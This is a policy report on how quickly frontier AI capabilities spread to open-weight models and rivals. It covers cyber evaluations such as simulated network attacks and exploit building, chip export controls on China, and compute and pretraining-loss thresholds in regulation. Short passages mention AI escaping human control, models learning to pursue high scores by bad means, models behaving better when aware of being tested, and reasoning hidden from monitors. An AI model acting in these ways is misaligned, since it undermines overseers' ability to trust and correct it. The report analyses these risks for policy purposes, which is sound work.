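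The simulation is easier than most real attacks. Nobody defends the network, setting off alarms carries no penalty, and the designers deliberately left a route through it.

The institutes also asked K3 to build working attacks that exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs inside the Chrome browser. It scored 32 percent, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2. K3 made partial progress but never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, the most serious outcome on the test. The strongest closed models achieved this for about 20 of the 41 flaws.

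Irregular, a private evaluator, reached a similar conclusion in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. It found that K3 was much more reliable than GLM-5.2 at long attacks and recovered well from failed approaches. K3 made progress on Irregular's hardest set of problems but produced no verified solution.

Open models have improved since then. In August, Z.ai reported that its GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known vulnerabilities, and came behind only those two at building attacks (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). Z.ai ran these tests itself, and the six-to-seven-month lag that Lee and Barry measured is less favorable. At first, Z.ai gave only selected security partners access to the model. By October, *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) had shown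 that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates, for about $1,000 per attack.

Attackers are already using open systems. Axios cites researchers at Dream who found that open-source AI agents had taken part in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) responds to a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures in October, which suggested to many people that AI's cyber risks had begun to materialise. Lambert's best guess is that efforts to patch the internet have sped up too, and he takes reports of overstretched security teams as a sign that the system is working.

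Defenders can also use open models, and people disagree about which side gains more. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Clem Delangue, who runs the model-sharing site Hugging Face, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. His company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, calls his argument overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. A ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, which is faster than a hospital can change its own.

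### What open-weight models can do in biology

The public evidence on biology is more limited. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models it tested, though less often than other Chinese models. The test didn't measure accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the answers would have helped anyone.

General science tests suggest that open models have nearly as much scientific knowledge as closed ones. GLM-5.2 answered 91 percent of the graduate-level science questions correctly, about the same as Claude Opus 4.8 and four points below GPT-5.5. On olympiad problems in physics, chemistry and biology, it scored 74.5 percent, while the closed models scored between 79 and 83. But making a pathogen takes practical laboratory skill, and neither test measures how much a model would help a novice acquire it. AISI also cautions against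 assuming that the lags it found in cyber abilities apply to other abilities.

### Thresholds that only closed models have passed

The cyber tests allow a clearer comparison. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the simulated network attack. K3, an open model, completed it about three months later.

| Threshold | Closed models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Complete the simulated network attack at least once | Passed, April 2026 | Passed by Kimi K3, July 2026 |
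| Complete it in most attempts | Passed: 6 and 7 of 10 for the best two | Not passed by Kimi K3: 1 of 10 |
| Run any code on the target in the browser test | Passed for about 20 of 41 flaws | Not passed by Kimi K3: 0 of 41 |
| Break into a better-defended network with no planted route | Passed, December 2026 | No result reported |

K3's failure in the browser test may no longer represent open models, given what GLM-5.3 has since done with published fixes. The last threshold is harder to reach. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network with stronger security controls than the earlier one. OpenAI's two newest models broke into it in every completed run, without human help and with their cyber safeguards turned off. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, and GLM-5.3 probably would too, because it trailed GPT-5.6 Sol at building attacks.

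If the lag stays at six to seven months, an open-weight model could pass this threshold by June or July 2027, counting from AISI's December 1 report. It could happen sooner, because GPT-6 Astra existed before AISI published the result. A model that fits on a gaming card might follow by the end of 2027 if the 6-to-12-month lag also holds for cyber attacks. That is doubtful, because nobody has measured that lag for long attacks, and small models tend to be weaker agents.

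### How long until someone could train such a model from scratch

The other route doesn't depend on anyone publishing weights. The earlier formula for how long software takes to make up for a chip restriction applies here too. If training a model with a dangerous ability takes *C*₀ FLOP today, better software divides this by *g* every year, and someone can gather *C*₁ FLOP outside the controls, they can train the model after

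*t* = ln(*C*₀/*C*₁) / ln(*g*)

years. Today's largest training runs use about 10²⁶ FLOP. A reasonable target for uncontrolled hardware is 10²³, a thousandth as much. At 40 percent of its rated speed, one RTX 4090 would need 47 years to perform 10²³ operations. A hundred cards would need between five and six months. Epoch AI gives the price of the newer RTX 5090 as under $2,500, so a hundred of those would cost less than $250,000.

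The table gives the years until a capability that now takes 10²⁶ FLOP could be achieved with each of three smaller compute budgets. Each budget is the compute that the hardware in the heading could deliver in five to six months.

| Fall in compute per year | Where the rate comes from | 10²⁴ FLOP (200 data-centre chips) | 10²³ FLOP (100 gaming cards) | 10²² FLOP (10 gaming cards) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
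| 2.2× | Small models, with better data | 5.8 | 8.8 | 11.7 |
| 3× | Predicting text, 2012–2023 | 4.2 | 6.3 | 8.4 |
| 6× | Benchmarks, most capable models | 2.6 | 3.9 | 5.1 |
| 16× | Catch-up, median | 1.7 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| 60× | Catch-up, weighted average | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.2 |

The estimate depends more on the rate of software efficiency gains than on the choice of compute budget. A tenfold error in either amount of compute shifts the estimate by about 2.1 years if efficiency improves 3-fold a year, but by only ten months if it improves 16-fold. For a group that can learn from stronger models, the most defensible rates are 10-fold to 20-fold a year, which give a wait of 2.3 to 3 years. At those rates, a hundred gaming cards could train an equivalent of today's largest models sometime in 2029.

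One past case gives a rough check. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and its June 2023 version answered 31 percent of the graduate-level science questions correctly. In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model that took 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP to train and answered 62 percent correctly. Because the newer model scored much higher, the compute needed to match GPT-4's score had fallen more than 38-fold in just over two years, or more than 5-fold a year. But OpenAI had its own unpublished methods and stronger models to learn from, and one benchmark can't show that the small model matched GPT-4 in everything.

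### What could make the projection wrong

The wait to train from scratch could be longer. Many past efficiency gains appeared only in large runs, so a group that never trains with more than 10²³ FLOP may see efficiency improve closer to 2.2-fold a year, and would then wait nearly nine years. The fast catch-up rates are also based on little data and partly reflect inefficient first models, which a follower can improve on only once.

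A small training budget also limits how many facts a model can learn. Gaming cards exchange data slowly, which can keep them below their rated speed when they train a model together. If a hundred of them sustained only 10 percent of that speed, a training run of 10²³ FLOP would take almost two years.

Other things could bring the date forward. Many capabilities already need less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate and scored almost as high as GPT-5. That requirement has to fall only 58-fold to reach 10²³, which takes about a year and a half at 16-fold a year and 3.7 years at 3-fold. A model specialised in one dangerous subject could need much less, as AlphaFold 2 did. Cheaper chips also help. If the computing power a dollar buys grows 1.3-fold a year, a budget of 10²³ FLOP at today's prices is enough for a capability that now needs 10²⁶ after 5.1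 years instead of 6.3 at 3-fold, and after 2.3 years instead of 2.5 at 16-fold. AI systems that speed up research could also raise *g*.

### Why downloading is so much faster

A group that downloads a model skips all of this. Kimi K3's weights are about 1.5 TB and take three and a half hours to download over a one-gigabit connection. Adapting an existing model to a particular purpose also takes far less compute than training one. The distillation run described earlier took about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which a hundred gaming cards could perform in a day and a half if they communicated well enough.

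For a capability that appears at the frontier today, the evidence therefore suggests three to eight months until someone publishes a comparable open-weight model, and six months to a year or more until one fits on a gaming card. Training an equivalent from scratch on a hundred such cards would become possible after two to six years of further progress, perhaps longer. The first two intervals depend on a few companies choosing to publish their weights, and only the third depends mainly on how fast training becomes more efficient.

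Those companies still need a lot of compute. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2.5 each took between 4 and 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, at least 40 times what a hundred gaming cards could perform in half a year. Chip controls can't recall a published model, but they can affect how soon its developer can train the next one.

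## What a lead in compute is still worth

More efficient software also helps the developers who already have the most chips. An improvement that lets a small developer match last year's best model lets a large one train a model better than this year's best. Chip controls could therefore preserve a lead even though they can't keep any particular ability scarce for long.

### One improvement, two effects

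Pilz, Heim and Brown set out this argument with a simple model in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2025). The price of chips determines how much compute a developer can buy, and the software determines what level of performance that compute achieves. When chips or software improve, a fixed level of performance gets cheaper to reach, which they call the access effect. For example, training a program to classify 93 percent of a standard set of images correctly cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. A fixed budget also buys better performance, which they call the performance effect.

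Suppose a large developer can put 10²⁶ FLOP into a training run and a small one only 10²⁴. With current methods, ability X takes 10²⁵ FLOP and a more advanced ability, Y, takes 10²⁷. Then software becomes ten times as efficient.

| | Compute needed for X | Compute needed for Y | Large developer can train | Small developer can train |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the gain | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ | X | neither |
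| After the gain | 10²⁴ | 10²⁶ | X and Y | X |

A software efficiency gain helps both the small developer and the large one. If ability rises with the logarithm of compute, as Ho, Denain and colleagues assumed when they estimated software progress from benchmarks, the gain raises both developers' ability by the same amount, and the large developer's lead in ability stays the same.

Faster software progress can still shorten the large developer's lead in time. The small developer will reach Y only when software has become another hundred times as efficient, which takes 4.2 years if efficiency improves 3-fold a year, 2.6 years at 6-fold and 1.7 years at 16-fold. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, use "critical period" for the time when only the large developer has a new ability, because society has that time to prepare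 before the ability spreads.

The model assumes that budgets stay constant and that everyone gets new methods at once, and both assumptions understate the large developer's lead. According to Pilz and colleagues, training GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in 2020, while GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million three years later. Training compute for notable models has grown fourfold a year since 2010. If the large developer's compute grows at that pace, the small developer's doesn't grow, and software efficiency improves sixfold a year, the critical period lengthens by about nine months every year. Leading companies have also become more secretive. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but almost none of this for GPT-4.

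The model also overstates the lead by assuming that developers have only the abilities of AI models they train themselves. In practice, followers can download open weights or train on a leader's outputs, so open-weight models have matched closed ones after three to eight months, far sooner than a hundredfold difference in compute would suggest.

A lead in compute also loses its value where better performance stops being useful. Programs have read handwritten digits with more than 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a developer with a thousand times its rivals' compute has little left to gain on that task. But in direct contests, such as financial trading, a tiny advantage can be worth a great deal, and the developer with the most compute may keep winning.

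### More copies, faster work and longer reasoning

A lead in chips is worth something even when everyone has the same model. If two states download the same open-weight model and one has twelve times as many chips, that state can run twelve times as many agents, or let each agent reason roughly twelve times as long. Software that cuts the computation needed to run the model to a third triples what each state can do, so the twelvefold difference remains.

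The state with more chips can also run its models faster. Serving fewer users on each rack of chips gives each user a faster model but reduces the rack's total output. A state with chips to spare can accept that loss, and the extra speed is useful in a contest such as finding a software flaw before an attacker does.

The advantages of having more compute have limits. In OpenAI's charts for o1, each doubling of the compute used to answer questions raised the model's mathematics score by only about nine points on average. Running extra copies of a model helps with work that divides into many independent parts, such as checking thousands of programs for flaws, but it helps much less when each step depends on the result of the one before.

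### Why efficiency can raise the demand for chips

Software that does the same work with fewer chips might reduce demand for them. Investors seem to have feared this in early 2025, when DeepSeek's sudden success wiped $1 trillion off American technology stocks (Gul, 2026, *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*).

The outcome depends on how strongly people respond to lower prices. Suppose that software makes each task *g* times cheaper, and that demand rises by a factor of *g*^ε, where ε is the price elasticity of demand. Each task now takes 1/*g* as much compute, so total compute use changes by a factor of

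*g*^(ε − 1)

A threefold efficiency gain raises total use 1.7-fold if ε is 1.5, but cuts it by about 40 percent if ε is 0.5. A rise in total use caused by greater efficiency is called the Jevons paradox, after the nineteenth-century economist who observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal.

The record so far looks like the first case. *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, an essay from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), points out that algorithms and chips have become steadily more efficient for ten years while developers have kept using more compute. A flagship Nvidia chip costs three times as much as one did five years earlier, after inflation. We can't estimate ε from this, because models also improved over those years and people would have wanted more of them even at constant prices.

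As efficiency rises, a state under export controls can do more with each chip it owns, but it also misses out on more computing work for each chip it can't buy. Smuggling also becomes more profitable.

### Harms that a lead doesn't prevent

The argument is weakest where a model can be dangerous without being the most capable. Kimi K3 trailed the best American models in cyber tests by UK AISI and CAISI but still completed a simulated attack on a company network. A better American model protects a clinic from such an attack only if someone first uses it to find and fix the clinic's security flaws.

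Pilz and colleagues accept this and list several conditions for a successful defence. The defender's model has to be sufficiently better than the attacker's, which is easier against an individual than against a state with its own chips. Somebody also has to pay for the work, because companies may have little reason to protect people who aren't their customers. Defensive systems may need legal permission to enter other people's networks, and detecting AI-driven manipulation could require reading private messages.

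Defence must also be feasible, and in biology it may not be. A model that predicts how proteins behave could help someone design a toxic agent, while a somewhat better model might still fail to find a cure. Even a perfectly designed cure would take time to test, manufacture and distribute. A seven-month lead is useful for patching software but may be far too short for developing a drug.

A lead helps even less against AI that escapes human control. A developer can't safely rely on a more advanced model for protection if it can't control that model either. If the leader recognises the danger and stops, better software will keep reducing the compute that a less careful developer needs to build the same AI.

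### The dispute over DeepSeek

The argument is stronger for rivalry between states, where relative position matters more. DeepSeek's releases became the main test of whether the United States could keep a lead by restricting chips. The US government published its AI Diffusion Rule on January 13, 2025, and DeepSeek released R1 a week later. *Silent Saboteurs* (Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen, 2025) describes American AI policy swinging from extreme confidence to self-doubt that week.

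Some observers concluded that the controls had backfired. In a passage IAPS quotes, John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution wrote that "scarcity fosters innovation". He expected China to combine its efficient methods with plentiful advanced chips once it could make its own. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' compute, but argues that developers adapt with better algorithms, memory management and synthetic data.

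IAPS replies that if having less compute were an advantage, companies would sell their chips and poorly equipped universities would lead the field. A shortage of compute can make engineers more efficient without making their company better off.

DeepSeek's saving also looks less surprising given the general trend. By Epoch AI's estimates, DeepSeek-V3 took about a sixth as much compute to train as GPT-4, which was released 21 months earlier. That works out to about 2.8 times less compute each year, the same as the long-run rate for language models. V3 was also a better model than GPT-4, so DeepSeek beat that rate, but probably not by enough to need a special explanation.

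Better methods improved DeepSeek's models during 2025 but didn't make up for having less compute. On Epoch AI's index, R1 scored 139 in January and V3.2-Exp scored 145 in September, with almost the same training compute. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released five weeks after R1, scored only about 2 points higher than R1, but OpenAI's GPT-5 scored about 5 points higher than V3.2-Exp. By Epoch AI's speculative estimate, GPT-5 took 17 times as much compute to train as V3.2-Exp.

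Supporters of the controls add that Chinese developers never had to manage without American chips or models. Anthropic calls the controls incredibly successful and attributes Chinese companies' near-parity to talent, loopholes and distillation. David Feith told a congressional committee in 2026 that recent news of smuggling and loopholes suggested vast quantities of advanced American technology had reached China. According to *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026), Nvidia chips in foreign data centres were decisive for developing Kimi K3. If these accounts are right, the success of Chinese models is good evidence that the existing controls leaked, and does little to show that well-enforced controls would fail.

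### How far behind China is

According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months through December 2025. The gap ranged from four to 14 months and was widest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4.

In 2026 the performance gap between American and Chinese AI models seemed to close and then reopen. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 percent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In July, Kimi K3 ranked above Claude Opus 4.8 on a leaderboard where users compare answers, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the American lead might have collapsed. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap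 at about 3 percent in October.

By December, no Chinese model was in the top ten of the Artificial Analysis index, a widely used ranking. The Chinese commentary *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (祁, 2026) gives scores of 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model. Much of this reversal came from a change in the test in late October, when Artificial Analysis added real software engineering, scientific tasks and more private questions. The same Kimi model had ranked fourth under the old version.

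Qi thinks the new version is fairer because it measures whether a model can finish long, difficult work. CAISI's private tests had also shown larger gaps than public ones. So the near-parity of the summer was probably real for short questions and conversation, but exaggerated for the agents that matter most in cyber attacks and research.

### How much compute each side has

The gap in chips is much wider. IAPS cites estimates that the United States has about 75 percent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity and China 15 percent, or five times as much. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* reports that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025, and tentatively estimates that the controls make their compute 60 percent more expensive. Together, these figures would mean American companies bought about 6.4 times as much computing power as Chinese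 ones.

On those figures, American companies' larger budgets explain more of the gap than the higher price does. At a 6-fold rate of software progress, paying 60 percent more for compute sets a developer back about three months, while having a quarter of the budget sets it back about nine. However, Chinese companies might have spent more if they could have bought the best chips legally.

Rhodium Group projected the gap under two American policies, comparing the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms. In the transactional scenario, Washington lets Chinese companies rent American chips through the large US cloud providers. In the strict scenario, it stops smuggling and unlicensed remote access and withdraws the H200 licences. These measures would double the projected 2027 gap from 6-fold to 12-fold. For 2030, the table gives projections for both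 slow and fast expansion of Chinese chip production.

The last two columns show each gap as a delay, calculated with the formula from the start of this report. The calculation assumes that both countries devote the same share of their compute to their largest training runs.

| Year and policy | China's chip production | Compute gap | Delay at 6-fold a year | Delay at 16-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
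| 2027, transactional | – | 7× | 13 months | 8 months |
| 2027, strict | – | 12× | 17 months | 11 months |
| 2030, transactional | grows slowly | 5× | 11 months | 7 months |
| 2030, transactional | grows fast | 3× | 7 months | 5 months |
| 2030, strict | grows slowly | 17× | 19 months | 12 months |
| 2030, strict | grows fast | 5× | 11 months | 7 months |

Each doubling of the compute gap lengthens the follower's delay by the time software progress takes to halve the compute needed for a given capability. That is about three months if efficiency improves 16-fold a year and nearly eight if it improves 3-fold. The faster rate fits the record better. With a sixfold gap, it implies a delay of about eight months, close to the seven that Epoch AI measured, though the match could be a coincidence.

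National totals may also make China's position look stronger than it is. Gul describes three leading American companies competing with a changing group of dozens of strong Chinese developers. If dozens of companies share China's smaller stock of chips, each has fewer for its largest training run, unless the state pools them.

### Whether controls slow China or speed its self-reliance

The best recent evidence that restrictions slow Chinese developers comes from people familiar with two of the companies. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects to take a year or more between major releases, up from six months, if it loses all its overseas compute. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but missed the date, partly because of American companies' defences against distillation.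 The new chip rule could delay the model into 2027.

These sources are anonymous, and the rule had been in force for only a week, so its effects on both companies are still forecasts. Z.ai has also responded as critics of controls would predict. On November 23 it released GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion parameters that the company says matches models with two to three trillion because of its design. Better design can make up for some of the missing chips, but Z.ai could presumably build a stronger model with the same design if it had more of them.

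The main argument against controls is that they create a protected market for Chinese chipmakers. FPRI's *The Ring of Global Compute and the Limits of Chip Export Controls* (2026) notes that Nvidia's Jensen Huang made this case for years, until he resigned as chief executive on November 12. Chinese companies that can't buy Nvidia chips have to buy Huawei's, and their money and feedback help Huawei improve. If they kept buying American chips, Washington could threaten to cut them off later. Nvidia also had billions of dollars in sales at stake, just as Anthropic has a commercial interest in slower Chinese competitors.

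Beijing is trying to become self-reliant. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes a central commission whose head also controls research funding for "bottleneck technologies", and a national network that pools computing power. China launched that network in 2022, the year the chip controls began, so it probably wanted independence before the controls had much effect. Selling China more chips might weaken Chinese companies' demand for Huawei's products without changing the government's aim.

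China may also want to make advanced chips and still be unable to. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that controls on chipmaking equipment have left China's leading manufacturer stuck with an older process. Even on very generous assumptions about how many chips Huawei makes, it projected that Huawei's total AI computing power would fall from 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2 percent in 2027. ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* expects no Chinese chip as good as Nvidia's H100 before late 2027, five years after the H100 came out. These projections favour the slow-growth rows of the table, but they assume that the equipment controls hold. If the controls fail, a ban on chip sales would have built up Huawei's market and preserved little of the American lead.

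The controls may also have made dangerous abilities spread faster. The German broadcaster DW reports that Chinese companies facing chip curbs prioritised open models built on "good enough" technology. Publishing weights lets other people run a model on their own chips, which suits a company with few of its own. Moonshot and its rivals also have other reasons to publish, such as winning users abroad, so it is unclear how much the controls influenced them. If the controls did encourage publishing, they gave small groups better models to download while helping the United States stay ahead of China.

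Rhodium Group thinks fear of Chinese retaliation and shifting influence in the White House will probably produce a muddled course between its two scenarios, while Beijing keeps pursuing self-reliance. The value of the extra months that strict enforcement could provide depends on whether AI systems soon take over the work of building their successors. If progress then accelerates sharply, a developer five months ahead could widen its lead, and it would have more chips to run its AI researchers. If the effects arrive gradually, China would reach the same abilities a few months later, and the United States would mainly have gained time to prepare for them.

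## How hardware controls could adapt to more efficient software

Many hardware controls rely on a numerical threshold, such as the number of operations in a training run or chips in a data centre. Better software makes these thresholds obsolete. Governments can revise them, but a revised rule usually has to cover smaller projects and cheaper machines, and therefore many more people who pose no danger.

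### Compute thresholds in current law

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high impact capabilities", and requires its developer to assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. In the United States, a 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act still use that threshold to define frontier models, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the EU and US schemes both relied on developers' own figures, with no independent way to check them.

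If software efficiency improves *g*-fold a year, a model trained just under a threshold *T* after *t* years is as capable as one that would originally have needed

*T* · *g*^*t*

If software efficiency improves 3-fold a year, then after three years a model trained with just under 10²⁵ FLOP matches one that would have needed 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the start. The table shows how far a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would have to fall to keep covering the same capability.

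| Years later | Threshold needed at 3× a year | At 6× a year | At 16× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 6.3 × 10²³ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²³ | 3.9 × 10²² |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²³ | 4.6 × 10²² | 2.4 × 10²¹ |

At the 16-fold catch-up rate, the threshold would have to fall below 10²³ FLOP within two years. A hundred gaming cards can perform that much computation in half a year.

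Article 51(3) of the AI Act lets the EU change its compute threshold but gives no formula. Ansari cites researchers who would raise it to 10²⁶ FLOP and review it periodically. Raising it makes sense if the aim is to regulate only the few leading developers, because their training runs keep growing and a fixed threshold covers more companies every year. But if the aim is to cover every model with a given dangerous capability, the threshold has to fall as software becomes more efficient, so a single threshold can't serve both aims for long.

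Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed on December 4 that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP to train. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) also reports his remark that relying on this threshold alone had left an incident involving the model-sharing site Hugging Face outside the rules. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in one run, according to 机器之心's account of the post that accompanied the disclosure.

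*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, calls this "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on verifying compute. Some proposed agreements would publish all algorithmic advances, assuming inspectors could watch every cluster large enough to use them. LessWrong user Vladimir Nesov replies that "most" does not rule out the largest models having taken more compute, and guesses 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Anthropic's Fable 5. Kaplan also says that compute is still perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A limit on all the chips a developer uses should therefore stay effective longer than a limit on any single training run.

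### Lowering the threshold, counting more, or testing the model

Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended that rules for large developers apply from 10²⁵ FLOP. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he thinks Anthropic trains its models more efficiently. The investor David Sacks objects that a bill with this threshold would eventually cover far smaller AI startups, and he says Anthropic wrote the bill, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

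Sacks is right about the direction. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours at the speed assumed in earlier examples, or $14 million if a chip rents for $2 an hour. Many startups can raise that. If the threshold fell 3-fold a year to keep up with software, after three years it would cover runs costing about $500,000, which a university department could afford. Exempting small companies would spare them the paperwork, but the exemption would also cover any that had a dangerous model.

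Even 10²⁵ FLOP is too high to cover some strong open-weight models, including DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2.5.

A regulator could instead count more of the compute that goes into a model. The AI Act's recitals already include fine-tuning and synthetic data generation, but this makes little difference to distillation. In the DeepSeek example, training the student model took about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and generating the 800,000 solutions with R1 would have added only about 3 × 10²⁰. Nearly all the compute went into training the teacher model, about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for R1's base model. Counting that too would make the student model's total more than 3,000 times larger, but then anyone who trained on R1's answers, even a hobbyist or a university student, would count as a large developer. People who train on web text also often can't tell which model wrote it, so they wouldn't know how much compute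 to add.

Inference is even harder to include. Reasoning models do better when they use more compute to answer, and no developer can know in advance how long each user will let a model reason. A rule on inference would therefore have to apply to whoever runs the model. In practice, cloud companies would have to report how much computing each large customer does.

Capability tests avoid these accounting problems because they directly measure what a model can do. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before release, but only if their developers agree. Ansari notes that this approach has no threshold to go out of date. The computing can be cheap, as in the institute's simulated network attack, though skilled testers cost much more.

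But testing happens after training, when someone could already steal the model, whereas a regulator can ask about planned compute beforehand. Someone also has to decide which of the many thousands of new models to test. The most workable solution is probably to use a low compute threshold only to trigger a test, and to impose the expensive duties only on models that do well in it. With a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, a startup with a harmless model would then have to get it tested but wouldn't need a compliance department. The threshold would still have to fall over time, but a mistake in setting it would matter less.

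### Limits on pretraining loss

In November 2026, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree on limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough, for example by finding a successor to reading a model's written reasoning. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes Pachocki as expecting "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI's best unreleased model was at 0.732 in November. At the pace that Cotra and Denain measured for 2026, OpenAI would reach that range between February and late March 2027.

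A loss limit fixes the main weakness of a FLOP threshold. If better methods let a developer reach the same loss with a third of the compute, the new model falls below the FLOP threshold but is still subject to the loss limit. A developer can also measure loss before reinforcement learning begins. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee who was unsure that loss is the right measure but thought it much better than compute alone, because so much recent progress has come from efficiency.

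Replying for Anthropic, Kaplan praised the idea of sharing the data but listed three drawbacks of using loss as a limit, including that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. He compared the loss of OpenAI's models with their scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
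| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit set at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

Kaplan also thinks developers could make their loss look worse while giving up almost nothing. Customers don't buy a model for its pretraining loss, whereas a developer who wants a worse capability score has to sell a worse product or lie. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the deliberately silly example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It has infinite perplexity because it gives zero probability to text that contains a Z, yet it could be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that, but they would need access to training code and data to catch anything subtler.

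The remaining drawback is that companies limited only in pretraining will put more effort into reinforcement learning on smaller models, which Kaplan considers less safe. A flaw in one of Anthropic's thousands of training environments can teach a model to pursue high scores by bad means. In an automated audit of four recent Claude models, the larger ones misbehaved less, with misbehaviour scores falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. This evidence is weak, as Kaplan partly concedes. Fable 5.2 was also the model most aware of being tested, which could explain its good behaviour. Kaplan also acknowledges OpenAI's opposite worry, that models with stronger pretraining can do more reasoning without writing it down where monitors can read it.

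Losses reported by different companies also can't be compared directly, because each company uses its own data and units, as Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 has a loss of 0.237 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 0.761, but the gap doesn't show that Anthropic is far ahead. Davidmanheim adds that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word, which makes each token easier to predict. Suppose one company splits a passage into 250 tokens with an average loss of 0.8, and another splits it into 400 tokens with an average of 0.5. Both have a total loss of 200, so they predict the passage equally well. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily prepare a shared test text and compare total losses on it.

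How much would a loss limit slow progress? Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, made an estimate from 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026 and ranging from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. He measured the loss of each base model on recent text, adjusted for differences in tokens, and fitted

ECI score = *a* + *b* · (loss) + *c* · (release date)

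Models with equal loss improved by 6.9 points a year (the coefficient *c*), while the best open-weight models gained 13.3 points a year. Models at a fixed loss therefore improved 52 percent as fast as the open-weight frontier, with a 95 percent interval of 35 to 75 percent. If this held for everyone, a loss limit could at most halve the speed of progress.

Ivanov doubts that the 52 percent figure would hold for leading companies under a real limit. They would move their best researchers and most of their chips to the stages it leaves open, which would push progress above 52 percent. But some of the improvement in his sample probably came from distilling stronger closed models, and a limit on those models would leave less to copy. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that today's pretrained models are good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher.

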